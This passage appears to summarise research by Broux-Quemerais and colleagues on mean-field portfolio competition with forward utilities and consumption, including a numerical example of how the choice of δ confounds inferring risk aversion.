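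Adding consumption makes the game harder to solve, even with forward utilities. In a finite group, everyone's spending is linked, and Broux-Quemerais and colleagues confirm their proposed equilibrium only in a restricted setting. In the mean-field limit, spending follows an equation that contains the group's average spending. They solve this equation explicitly under additional assumptions about how preferences for consumption change. Unlike the spending rates in Fu's formula, theirs are random even though the market parameters are constant.

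They argue that forward utilities suit investors who do not want to commit to a horizon or a model of the distant future. With forward utilities, a manager also needs to know only what competitors have done so far, not what they will do up to a final date. But today's utility function does not determine how utility will change, so someone has to choose δ. Broux-Quemerais and colleagues suggest choosing it to match a portfolio the investor is known to want.

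This makes it difficult to infer an investor's risk aversion from their portfolio. Without competition, an investor who holds 40% in the example stock could have γ = 5 and δ = 0, or γ = 2 and δ = −0.24. If the stock's volatility doubled to 40%, the first type of investor would reduce the holding to 10%, while the second would short the stock, holding −5%.
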